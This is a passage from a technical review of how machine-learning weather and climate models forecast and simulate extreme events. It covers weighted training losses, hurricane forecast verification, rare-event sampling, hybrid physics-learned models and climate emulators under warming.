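With γ = 20, forecasts of the tail improved nearly as much as before, and the ordinary CRPS worsened by less than 2%. The method also needed a lot of data. Training on a single station helped little, but training on many stations together gave consistent gains. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) found a similarly strong trade-off for linear models in the Netherlands, even after tuning the weights.

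More flexible models may be less affected. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of correcting 72-hour wind forecasts at the same British stations: a linear formula, a neural network that adjusts a distribution of fixed shape, and a generative network whose distribution has no fixed shape. With ordinary CRPS training, all three could give unreliable probabilities for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%, even when their probabilities were reliable overall.

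They then added either the threshold-weighted CRPS to the loss or a direct penalty for miscalibration in the tail. That penalty measures whether strong winds occur as often as forecast, and whether they exceed the threshold by the forecast amounts. The table shows the change relative to ordinary training, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
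|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear formula | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| Network, fixed shape | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Network, fixed shape | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |

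The figure of −187% is large in relative terms because the linear formula had very little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. For both neural networks, adding the threshold-weighted CRPS roughly halved the miscalibration in the tail, with almost no deterioration elsewhere. This fits the theory, since a flexible model can improve one part of the distribution with less deterioration in another.

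The improvement was mostly in calibration: the predicted probabilities of strong wind became more reliable, but the forecasts contained little new information about when strong wind would occur. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also measures how well forecasts distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones, improved by less than 0.5% for all three models.

In the same experiment, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting parameters. The versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS greatly reduced this variation. A developer who trains a network once and checks only its CRPS could easily end up with a version that is poorly calibrated in the tail.

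These are small models that correct physics-based forecasts at individual stations. Trials in models that forecast the weather itself have mostly used simpler weights.

### HRRRCast: moderate weights for intense storms

HRRRCast, a diffusion model from the US weather agency NOAA, forecasts weather over the contiguous United States on a 3 km grid. It is trained mainly on analyses from HRRR, NOAA's physics-based regional model. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a version that gives more weight to intense rain and strong radar echoes in training. The weight rises smoothly from about 1 to 3 as the value goes from four to ten standard deviations above normal. All other variables keep the ordinary squared error.

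The cap limits how much the weighting distorts predicted probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, giving intense storms a weight of 3 raises the predicted chance of one from 10% to 25%. Some nowcasting systems use weights of up to 800, which would raise a predicted chance of 1% to 89% if the model learned its target perfectly.

Carpenter and colleagues chose the cap by training versions of an earlier 6 km model with different weights. They scored each version with the fractions skill score, which compares how much of a neighbourhood has heavy rain in the forecast and in reality, so a near miss gets some credit. Weighting improved the scores for both rain and radar echoes, especially after the first few hours. A maximum weight of 3 generally worked best for echoes. Raising it to 5 brought little further benefit for rain and made the distribution of echo strengths less realistic. Another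 formula, whose weights kept growing with intensity, produced unrealistically heavy rain and strong echoes, consistent with the theory of outcome weighting.

These tests are good evidence that moderate weighting can help. They do not show how it affected the reliability of forecast probabilities.

Results from the full 3 km model are harder to attribute to the weighting, because the model also has a finer grid, three times as many years of training data and a revised network. Over seven months in 2026, single HRRRCast forecasts predicted weak echoes better than HRRR did, but were slightly worse at the strongest ones when scored point by point. In a separate test of single forecasts, skill for rain above 11.5 mm an hour fell substantially after the first few hours. The ensemble average did better, and in the latest version it beat HRRR for rain of up to about 75 mm an hour.

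Even with outcome weighting, the HRRRCast ensemble forecast too little rain on average over three-hour periods, while HREF, NOAA's physics-based ensemble, forecast too much. Where HRRRCast gave its highest probabilities of more than 25 mm in three hours, that much rain fell about 39% of the time, compared with 16% for HREF. HRRRCast was therefore overconfident about heavy rain, as one would expect from outcome weighting, but HREF, which had no such weighting, was more overconfident.

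### TailWeather: lower error and worse detection

Giving extremes more weight in training can also make a model worse at detecting them. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) introduced a global dataset that grades each day's heat, cold, rain and wind in ERA5 by how unusual it was for the place. The paper used these grades to train a small network that corrects FourCastNet's forecasts of temperature and wind. The loss gave more weight to places and days with more extreme weather. FourCastNet's parameters stayed fixed, and the corrected forecasts were not fed back into FourCastNet for its next step.

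The correction cut the root-mean-square error of wind forecasts seven days ahead by 30 to 55%, but detection of extremes became worse for every hazard tested, at every lead time and in both test years. The largest drop was for extreme wind one day ahead, where the detection score fell by 0.45 (a perfect forecast scores 1).

Liu and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish why. Smoothing lowers squared error and hides extremes, so it could explain part of the reduction in error, but probably not all of it. In the bell-curve example, shrinking an unbiased forecast that varies as much as the weather cuts its error by at most 29%, even if the forecast contains no information. FourCastNet's winds at day seven probably had other faults, such as a systematic bias, that a small network could correct.

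The weights may also have had little effect on wind because the network corrects the eastward and northward components separately. If a strong wind is equally likely to come from the south or the west, extra weight on both outcomes does not strengthen the average of the components. This explanation fits the day-seven forecasts better than the day-one forecasts, because wind direction is much more certain on day one. Training on forecasts of up to seven days may have caused the correction to smooth the early days as well.

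### Losses that penalise underestimates

Another approach penalises a forecast more heavily for being too mild than for being too extreme. *ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies such a loss to a global model with a 0.25-degree grid, based on the Chinese model FengWu. It reports better scores on extremes than leading learned models and a physics-based model, with competitive average accuracy.

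They attribute the muting of extremes to the skewed distribution of maximum values, and argue that squared error works well for data that follow a bell curve. However, extremes are muted in the bell-curve example even without skew. Their loss also introduces its own bias. In the temperature example, counting squared errors five times as much when the forecast is too low gives 33.6 °C, the same as an outcome weight of five.

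ExtremeCast has two further components, so its results do not show the effect of the loss alone. A diffusion model adds detail to the forecast. A final step then makes 50 copies of the forecast with random noise added, sorts all their values, and uses them to widen the range of the original forecast while keeping its values in the same order. This makes the hottest places hotter and the coldest colder without adding information about where extremes will occur. Widening the range can directly improve one of the scores used to evaluate ExtremeCast, which compares extreme values in the forecast with those in the data.

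In an earlier trial, *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022) trained networks to forecast surface temperature 1 to 28 days ahead on a grid of about 200 km. Compared with squared error, exponential losses that emphasise extremes significantly improved heatwave forecasts and barely reduced general skill. A short period of retraining gave most of the benefit. However, a forecast can become biased with little loss of average accuracy. If its typical error is 2 °C, a constant bias of 0.5 °C raises its root-mean-square error by only 3%, but could produce many more false heatwave alarms.

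### Do weights fade during training?

Research on image recognition once suggested that weights might have no effect after long training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave errors on one animal up to 256 times the weight of errors on the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but the effect mostly disappeared after many passes through the data.

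The networks had learned to classify every training image correctly, so they no longer had to accept errors on one animal to avoid errors on the other. Removing images of one animal from the training data did have a lasting effect, as did combining the weights with a penalty on large parameters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical account of why the weights' effect faded in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

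Global weather models, by contrast, do not fit their training data completely. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, while its training states contain about 13 trillion numbers, so it cannot memorise them all. Errors remain throughout training, and the loss weights continue to determine which errors count most. The lasting differences between HRRRCast's versions support this.

A network could still nearly memorise a few events, and a large weight on one record heatwave would make this more likely. Weighting also cannot emphasise events of a strength that is missing from the training data, such as the strong cyclones removed from FourCastNet's training.

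## Can added examples or built-in physics extend what a model can forecast?

If the training data contain no example of an event, developers can add one from a simulation or a specialised archive. They can also leave part of the forecast to a physics-based model. Simulated extremes are promising, but there is very little evidence yet from retraining weather models on them. Storm archives and hybrid models have clearly improved forecasts, although mostly of events with precedents.

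### Rare-event sampling

A physics-based climate model can produce heatwaves hotter than any on record, but it does so rarely. Studying a thousand-year heatwave by simply running the model takes at least ten thousand simulated years. Rare-event sampling reduces the computation needed by ending simulations heading for ordinary weather and branching those heading for an extreme.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used the method to study week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a fairly simple global climate model. For a target week starting on 1 August, it works as follows:

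1. PlaSim starts 400 simulations on 2 July from slightly different states.
2. Every five days the simulations pause, and a learned model makes 100 forecasts of the target week from each one. The average forecast temperature is that simulation's score.
3. The algorithm copies simulations with high scores and ends some with low scores, keeping the total at 400. It skips this step in the early rounds so that the simulations have time to diverge.
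4. Each copy receives a tiny random change, since identical copies would produce identical weather.
5. The remaining simulations run to the end of the target week.

In the first round of selection, the expected number of copies of simulation i is

copies = e^(C·θᵢ) / ( average of e^(C·θ) over all simulations )

where θ is the score and C sets how strongly the selection favours heat.

Copying makes heatwaves too common among the simulations, so each simulation has a weight that corrects for this. Suppose 10 of 100 simulations look promising and are replaced by an average of 5.5 copies each, while about half of the other 90 end, keeping the total at 100. If 11 of the 55 copies produce a record heatwave and none of the other simulations do, 11% of the simulations contain a record. But each of those 11 counts as only 1/5.5 of a simulation, so the estimated probability of a record heatwave is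 2%.

With 400 simulations, Lancelin and colleagues accurately estimated return periods up to 50,000 years, the longest they could check. The same number of ordinary simulations gave accurate estimates only up to about 50 years. Their method produced examples of 10,000-year heatwaves over 100 times more efficiently. The precision of the estimated probability improved by a similar factor for the Midwest, but only about tenfold for the rarest heatwaves over France.

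Lancelin and colleagues trained the learned model on 100 simulated years. It guided the sampling well, since it only had to rank the simulations roughly in the right order. But it was a poor substitute for PlaSim. When they used it alone to generate 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong return periods even for events that occur about once a decade.

### Ensemble boosting

Ensemble boosting starts from an extreme, such as a heatwave, that has already occurred in a long simulation. Researchers take the simulated weather from shortly before the event, make many copies with very small changes, and run the model forward from each one. Some runs produce no heatwave, others produce a similar one, and a few may produce a stronger one.

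Restarting the simulation two days before the peak gives near-copies of the original event, but restarting it a month before gives mostly ordinary weather. Basic boosting also doesn't give the likelihood of the examples it produces. Lancelin and colleagues describe a recent extension that estimates probabilities by treating the restart as a single round of branching.

### Training on simulated extremes

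For years, researchers have planned to train models on such simulations. *Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast* (2021) describes work to improve heatwave forecasts with data from rare-event simulations. Four years later, Lancelin and colleagues still presented retraining as a future use of their method. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the largely untested remedies.

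The most direct result is still the improvement Smart Cities Dive reported from as few as five simulated extremes. A news report of one group's finding is weak evidence, and it does not establish how large the gain would be for a current global model or whether ordinary forecasts would get worse.

As with outcome weights, a network trained only on simulations that ended in a heatwave would learn to expect heatwaves too often. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every five-day stretch, including those from simulations that the algorithm later ended. This works because the algorithm selects simulations by their state at each pause, and the next five days then follow the model's physics. With boosting, researchers would likewise need to keep the runs in which the heatwave didn't develop.

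The main drawback is that the network inherits the simulator's errors. If a climate model makes thousand-year heatwaves 3 °C too cool, sampling more of them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 3 °C too low. Observations can reveal such an error in milder heatwaves, but they contain few or no thousand-year events for comparison. Lancelin and colleagues leave open how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones. PlaSim's grid, with only nine points covering the region around France, is also too coarse to supply realistic examples of a cyclone's inner winds or a cloudburst. The method works with more detailed models too, but each simulation then needs much more computing.

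### A storm archive for Google DeepMind's cyclone model

Training on real storm records avoids the simulator's errors. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a cyclone model built on FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an international archive of best-track records covering nearly 5,000 storms. The model predicts the global weather along with each cyclone's position, peak wind and extent.

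For storms from 2023 to 2025, its three-day forecasts had average errors of about 100 km in position and 11 knots (5.7 metres per second) in peak wind. Google DeepMind reports that these forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The archive probably helps mainly by correcting the strength of storms that ERA5 contains but makes too weak. Training on it may also explain how a model with a 28 km grid predicts intensity so well, because the model can learn to predict the peak wind as a separate number without reproducing the narrow ring of strong winds on its grid. Google DeepMind calls the reason for the accuracy at this resolution an open question. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also performed well.

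By contrast, ECMWF's AIFS predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms (WPLG Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a statistical correction that, in retrospective tests, cut the 2025 intensity errors to about a third of their original size. The uncorrected forecasts therefore contained useful information about intensity in muted form. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

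### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its own forecasts and those of the main models against best-track records after each season. The table gives average errors for three-day forecasts in 2025, converted from the figures of Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*:

| Forecast | Atlantic position (km) | Atlantic peak wind (m/s) | Eastern Pacific position (km) | Eastern Pacific peak wind (m/s) |
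|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, ensemble average | 123 | 7.5 | 84 | 6.6 |
| NHC official forecast | 151 | 7.5 | 97 | 5.4 |
| HAFS-A, US hurricane model | 198 | 8.3 | 158 | 7.1 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 190 | 15.2 | 131 | 10.4 |
| GFS, US global model | 238 | 13.3 | 145 | 8.8 |

Google DeepMind's model had the smallest position errors in both oceans, but its advantage in intensity was smaller. In the eastern Pacific, HAFS-A had lower wind errors at four and five days, and the NHC's forecasters beat the Google model at every lead time. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which came before the Google model was available.

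This verification is not fully independent, because Cangialosi and Martinez helped write Google DeepMind's paper on the model. So did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures below. However, the NHC scores forecasts by a fixed procedure, which leaves little room for favouring one model.

Hurricane Melissa, the hardest test of 2025, struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 82 metres per second, equalling the Atlantic record for landfall. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that, of the models, Google's predicted the track best, about as well as the NHC or slightly better. But the NHC had smaller intensity errors than every model up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 21 metres per second, the NHC predicted 64 metres per second over western Jamaica, and nearly three days ahead it forecast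 a Category 5 landfall.

Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC by predicting Melissa's rapid intensification. This is compatible with the NHC's lower errors, because forecasters could see the individual ensemble members, while the official scores use their average. Averaging can understate a storm's peak intensity. Google DeepMind ran 50 members in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, which makes it easier to estimate the chance of a rare outcome.

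By 6 September 2026, the Google model's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, according to Franklin's figures in WPLG Local 10. Its intensity errors were similar to the NHC's, and a bias-corrected blend of several models did better. The Google model was less consistent from run to run. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, had the smallest track errors but shifted far more than the NHC's, which makes evacuation decisions harder.

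Hurricane Isaias reached Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a company whose founder co-authored the Google paper. Three days ahead, the Google model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States put landfall too far west and at least a day late. They also favoured a weaker storm than the learned models did. But NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists Isaias as the year's only Atlantic hurricane, so the season provides little evidence about the strongest storms.

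### Extrapolation or better coverage?

Melissa was not in the model's training data, because the version used in 2025 was trained only on data up to 2024. Hugging Face's *weathernext cyclones* lists a separate version for each season. But the archive includes many other Category 5 cyclones, and at least one had stronger winds than Melissa had at landfall. Hurricane Patricia reached about 95 metres per second off Mexico in 2015.

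The forecasts of Melissa therefore do not demonstrate extrapolation. A simpler explanation is that the training data included enough strong cyclones, with realistic wind speeds, for the model to predict how another might develop. FourCastNet could also forecast new Category 5 storms when its training data included strong ones.

Researchers could settle the question by removing every cyclone above Category 2 from both the atmospheric data and the storm archive, retraining the model and testing it on storms like Melissa. Removing them from only one source would leave examples in the other. Google DeepMind has released the model's code and parameters, which should make this test easier for outside groups.

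### Steering a physics-based model

Hybrid models use the equations of a physics-based model to produce at least part of the forecast. They are meant to combine learned models' skill at large-scale patterns with physics-based models' skill at intensity and fine detail.

Spectral nudging combines the two by splitting the physics-based forecast into broad and fine patterns. As the forecast runs, a small correction pulls the broad patterns towards those of the learned model:

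new pattern = physics-based pattern + α · (learned pattern − physics-based pattern)

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. The pull does not directly correct the fine patterns, so the equations can still produce a sharp front or an intense band of rain.

Messori and colleagues describe a test in which GraphCast steered GEM, Canada's physics-based model, making GEM's forecasts more accurate while preserving their fine detail. A similar Chinese system combined FuXi with the physics-based model CMA-GFS. FuXi improved the forecasts of large-scale circulation, rain location and cyclone tracks, while CMA-GFS supplied the intensity of the rain and cyclones.

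A learned model can also supply the weather at the edges of a regional physics-based model. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers ran the regional model WRF with boundary conditions from either Pangu-Weather or the American GFS. The forecasts had useful scores for areas with 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather, compared with 3 days with GFS. The gain is large but comes from a single event.

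Steering a physics-based model towards a learned model's forecast should help most when ordinary large-scale weather produces a small-scale extreme. It is less suitable when the large-scale pattern is itself extreme, as in a record heatwave. If the learned model underestimates the heatwave, steering could weaken a heatwave that the physics-based model would otherwise have predicted correctly.

### Learned correction and combination

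The most common hybrid runs a physics-based model as usual, then uses a learned model to correct its output for the biases and local effects revealed by past errors. In Messori and colleagues' review, one network reduced WRF's rainfall errors by 13 to 16% and did best on extreme events, and another reduced wind gust errors by 47%. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, learned correction reduced HRES's errors over mountainous terrain by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed.

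These comparisons mostly use uncorrected physics-based forecasts, so they do not show that a hybrid beats a learned model with a similar correction. Learned forecasts can also improve a great deal when corrected, as the AIFS cyclone correction shows. Better evidence comes from ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, where a system that corrected both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS beat six weather centres and AIFS itself.

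Methods that correct physics-based forecasts can also fail to extrapolate. A random forest, one method used for heavy rain, predicts by averaging past outcomes. If it predicts an amount directly, that amount can never exceed the largest in its training data, however extreme the physics-based forecast is. A network that adds a correction to the forecast doesn't have this limit. If it has learned to add 2 °C in hot weather, it can turn a forecast of 41 °C into 43 °C even if the old record was 42 °C. But the correction may be wrong if the physics-based model's errors are different in unprecedented heat.

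A network can also decide how much to rely on each model. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, combine Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi, HRES and the average of the IFS ensemble:

forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅ + r

The weights w add up to 1, and r is a further correction. The network computes w and r for each grid point and lead time from the starting state and the five forecasts. In tests on data from 2020, the combination had lower average errors than any of the five at nearly every lead time, and it also did better on heavy rain.

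A separate version combines forecast cyclone positions instead of weather maps, so it does not blur the storms. Compared with an equally weighted average of the models, it reduced track errors by about 10% at 36 hours and landfall position errors by 13 to 15% between 60 and 84 hours.

Wang and colleagues found that the network combining the models gave HRES the lowest average weight, although HRES did best in Zhang and colleagues' test of record-breaking weather. A network trained for overall accuracy can therefore learn to rely least on the model that would be most useful in a rare event, so combining models does not remove the influence of the training loss.

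### NeuralGCM's physical core

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues at Google presented in 2024, combines equations and a network within each forecast step. Its physical core solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air. A neural network then takes the column of air above each grid point and estimates how clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes change its temperature, humidity and wind:

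change in state = change from the equations + change from the network

The developers wrote NeuralGCM's core so that, during training, they can calculate how each of the network's parameters affects the forecast several days later. The network therefore learns to work with the core's equations over many steps, instead of correcting a finished forecast. Google presents NeuralGCM as a fast model for longer-range simulations and large ensembles.

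The physical core of a hybrid model such as NeuralGCM applies the same equations to familiar and unfamiliar winds, which may help the model extrapolate. But in NeuralGCM, the heating from condensation that drives a tropical cyclone comes from the neural network rather than those equations. If the training data contain no strong cyclones, the network has to estimate the heating for conditions absent from that data. NeuralGCM's original versions also have grid spacings of roughly 80 to 300 km, too coarse to resolve a cyclone's inner winds.

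Sun and colleagues also ask whether a network would extrapolate better if it had to obey known physical balances, such as the one between wind and pressure in a cyclone. Their experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the FourCastNet version trained on all the data violated that balance too and still forecast strong cyclones. A removal experiment on NeuralGCM would test more directly whether built-in equations can make up for missing examples.

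## What does this imply for rare events in longer simulations and in other learned systems?

A forecast of an extreme starts from observed weather, which often already contains the first signs of it. An engineer designing a dam, however, needs to know how often rain of a given severity will fall there over many centuries. To estimate that, a learned model has to run freely for thousands of years and produce the right number of extremes by itself. Learned models can now run for that long with little compute, and they do produce weather beyond their training data. But they often get the frequency of extremes wrong, and many respond unrealistically to a warmer climate. Some of the reasons for these errors apply to neural networks in general.

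### Why return periods are harder than forecasts

When GraphCast forecast the Dubai storm, its starting state already contained the large-scale pattern that would bring the rain. A free-running simulation receives only slowly changing outside inputs, such as sunlight and sea surface temperature, so the model has to produce such patterns itself, as often as the real atmosphere does. Its accuracy can be judged only from statistics over many simulated days, not from the weather on any single day.

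Small errors in those statistics have large effects in the tail. If daily temperature anomalies follow a bell curve and a model's spread is 5% too narrow, days more than two standard deviations above normal would occur 77% as often as they should. Days more than four standard deviations above normal would occur only 40% as often as they should, making their return period two and a half times too long. An error of 5% is realistic, since *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) found that eight learned climate models tended to underestimate day-to-day variability, typically by 2 to 10%.

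Return periods are also harder to check. In Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather*, the climate scientist Alexander Wikner compares a once-a-century event to a coin with a one-in-a-hundred chance of landing heads each year. A 100-year record has a 37% chance of containing no such event. Even the thousand or so years of data that Wikner suggests would contain about ten such events, give or take three. *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning* (Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can directly check a learned model's return periods beyond the length of the historical record.

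### A test against 92,000 simulated years

The same group avoided this problem by replacing the real atmosphere with PlaSim, the simple climate model from their work on rare-event sampling. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two climate emulators on 100 years of PlaSim weather in an unchanging climate. Climate emulators are learned models that imitate a climate model or a reanalysis over long periods. Each emulator then generated 92,000 years of weather, which the researchers compared with 92,000 years of PlaSim weather that the emulators had not seen.

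Both emulators ran stably, with average errors of a few per cent, and produced heatwaves much more extreme than those in the 100 training years. The weather patterns during their 100 most extreme hot spells over France resembled PlaSim's. But the return periods could be wrong. The emulator based on Pangu-Weather consistently underestimated extremes, which Wikner and colleagues attribute to spectral bias. Both emulators had seasonal errors, apparently because they did not track soil moisture.

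The usual alternative is extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the highest values in a record and extends the curve to rarer events. For heatwaves with a return period of 2,000 years, the emulators could do better than this method, and correcting their mean and standard deviation helped considerably. This improvement makes sense if the main error is a slightly wrong spread, because 100 years are enough to measure the spread on ordinary days. The correction would not help if the tail had the wrong shape.

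These results are more encouraging than those of Lancelin and colleagues, whose learned model for guiding PlaSim gave wrong return periods even for once-a-decade events. They also seem to conflict with FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones. The difference may arise because an unprecedented heatwave can develop from familiar conditions, such as high pressure that lasts a few days longer than usual, whereas a Category 5 cyclone requires winds and heating that are absent from training data containing only weak cyclones. PlaSim's coarse grid and unchanging climate also made the test easier than the real problem.

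### 10,560 years of American weather

Paciorek and Cooley (2025) applied the idea to the contiguous United States in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*. They used the ERA5-trained version of ACE2, a one-degree emulator from the Allen Institute for AI. Simulating 10,560 years, with the sea temperatures of 2001 to 2022 on repeat, took the equivalent of about 18 days on one high-end graphics processor.

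In the longer ACE2 simulation, the highest daily rainfall and temperature at each place generally exceeded the maximum in 83 years of ERA5. This is weak evidence that ACE2's extremes are realistic, because the longer record would contain the higher maximum more than 99% of the time even if the two climates were identical. An emulator with too much variability would be even more likely to exceed the ERA5 maximum.

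The shape of the tail is more informative. Extreme value theory describes how values X behave above a high threshold u with the formula

P( X > x | X > u ) = [ 1 + ξ·(x − u)/σ ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, while a negative ξ means rainfall has a maximum. Suppose daily rain passes 100 mm once a year on average and σ is 20 mm. The 10,000-year rainfall is then about 400 mm if ξ is 0.1, but only 220 mm if ξ is −0.1.

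Earlier studies of rainfall mostly found positive values of ξ, but Paciorek and Cooley found negative values at 56% of grid points. They suggest that the earlier estimates may have been too high because statisticians working with short records must include many moderate storms. Alternatively, ACE2's tail may be lighter than the real one, in which case a dam designed from its output could be too small.

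For most places and return periods, the statistical uncertainty was below 15% for rainfall and below 5% for temperature. These figures measure the precision of the simulation's estimates for ACE2's own climate. Paciorek and Cooley did not test whether that climate has realistic extremes, and they note that such a test is difficult or impossible for the rarest events.

### Inherited errors and missing soil moisture

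Some of an emulator's errors come from its training data. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) compared versions of ACE2 trained on ERA5 and on SHiELD, an American physics-based model, to separate these errors from those the emulator creates. The temperature anomaly that marks the start of the hottest 1% of summer days is 13% larger in SHiELD than in ERA5. It was 9% and 10% larger than in ERA5 in the two emulators trained on SHiELD, while the emulator trained on ERA5 stayed within 4% of ERA5.

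These extremes are frequent, since the hottest 1% of summer days is about one day a year at each place. The same caution applies to *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a newer emulator with a 3 km grid matches its physics-based parent up to the 99.9999th percentile over ten years. Ten years of hourly data contain fewer than 90,000 values per place, so estimating a one-in-a-million value requires pooling data from many places. The result is good evidence about intense weather somewhere on Earth, but little evidence about thousand-year events at one location.

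Gan Zhang also found an error that the emulators introduced. Dry soil keeps heating the air for weeks, but ACE2 does not include soil moisture. In summer, the correlation between a day's land temperature and later temperatures fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 11 days in ERA5 and 12 in SHiELD. The emulators also reproduced only about a fifth of the link between rainfall and evaporation two to four weeks later. An emulator could therefore produce the right number of hot days but too few of the long heatwaves that accompany drought.

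### Warmer climates

Warming is already a problem for ordinary forecasts. Landsberg and Barnes, in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that learned models forecast northern winters over land that are too cold, with temperatures like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the weather models the bias was strongest for the hottest temperatures, which suggests they had trained on too few examples of modern heat. The climate scientist William Collins says in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026) that "climate represents a future for which we do not have data", and projections for later this century go much further beyond the training data than ordinary forecasts do.

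A standard test raises the temperature of the whole ocean surface by 2 or 4 °C. In physics-based models, the air over the sea warms by about the same amount and the land warms more. Henn and colleagues ran this test on learned models trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014. The higher-resolution version of NeuralGCM, which has a physical core, and DLESyM, which does not, gave results fairly close to those of a physics-based model. Two others warmed, but no more over land than over the sea. The remaining three, including a version of ACE2, warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land, which is physically implausible.

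Even NeuralGCM warms too little. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that the model's near-surface air warmed by 0.86 °C for each degree of ocean warming, compared with 1.05 °C in physics-based models. These tests concern average temperature, but an error in the average will also cause an error in the frequency of extreme heat.

A learned model can match past warming and still respond unrealistically to a warming ocean. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports trends from −0.28 to 1.18 °C in the learned models, even though they had trained on those years, and from 0.63 to 1.06 °C in physics-based models. The original ACE2, which also takes carbon dioxide concentration as an input, reproduced the warming well. But when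 Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide constant and let only the ocean warm, ACE2's land warming disappeared. In a similar test, physics-based models retained about two-thirds of their land warming.

Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together throughout the training period, so the network could not learn from training which of them warms the land. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) had already acknowledged in *ACE2* that the model's separate responses to the two were not entirely realistic. The rules of the comparison by Henn and colleagues exclude carbon dioxide as an input because it can lead to overfitting. Carbon dioxide rises steadily, so a network can use its level to tell the date and learn when past events such as El Niños occurred.

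*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes another shortcut. Because tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, a network learns to rely on persistence, and its simulated atmosphere may then fail to warm when the ocean suddenly does. A sudden increase in carbon dioxide can cause the opposite error. *A Step Toward AI Modeling of the Whole Earth System* (Eos) reports that when researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in a version of ACE2 with a simple ocean, the atmosphere shifted almost at once to its final climate, long before the ocean had warmed.

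Better training data may help. Gavin reports early results suggesting that an emulator learns more about cause and effect from simulations with almost random changes in ocean temperature than from realistic ones. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), hiding some inputs during training, combined with removing global averages, improved results on unfamiliar climates. Another option is to train on physics-based simulations of the future, although the emulator then inherits any errors in the physics-based model. For one such emulator, *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports errors mostly within 10% for extreme values at the end of the century, with larger errors for rarer events.

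*Deep Learning Atmospheric Models Reliably Simulate Out-of-Sample Land Heat and Cold Wave* (Meng, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) tested NeuralGCM and DLESyM on the early 20th century, before their training data begin. Both simulated the frequency of heatwaves and cold waves about as well as a physics-based model. But that period was cooler than the training years, so the results don't show how the models handle unprecedented warmth.

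### Neural networks far from their training data

Many neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input and w and b are learned parameters. If the input keeps moving in one direction, each unit eventually either stays at zero or grows in a straight line, so their sum eventually follows a straight line too. Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021) that, for simple networks of this kind, the output approaches a straight line soon after the input leaves the training range.

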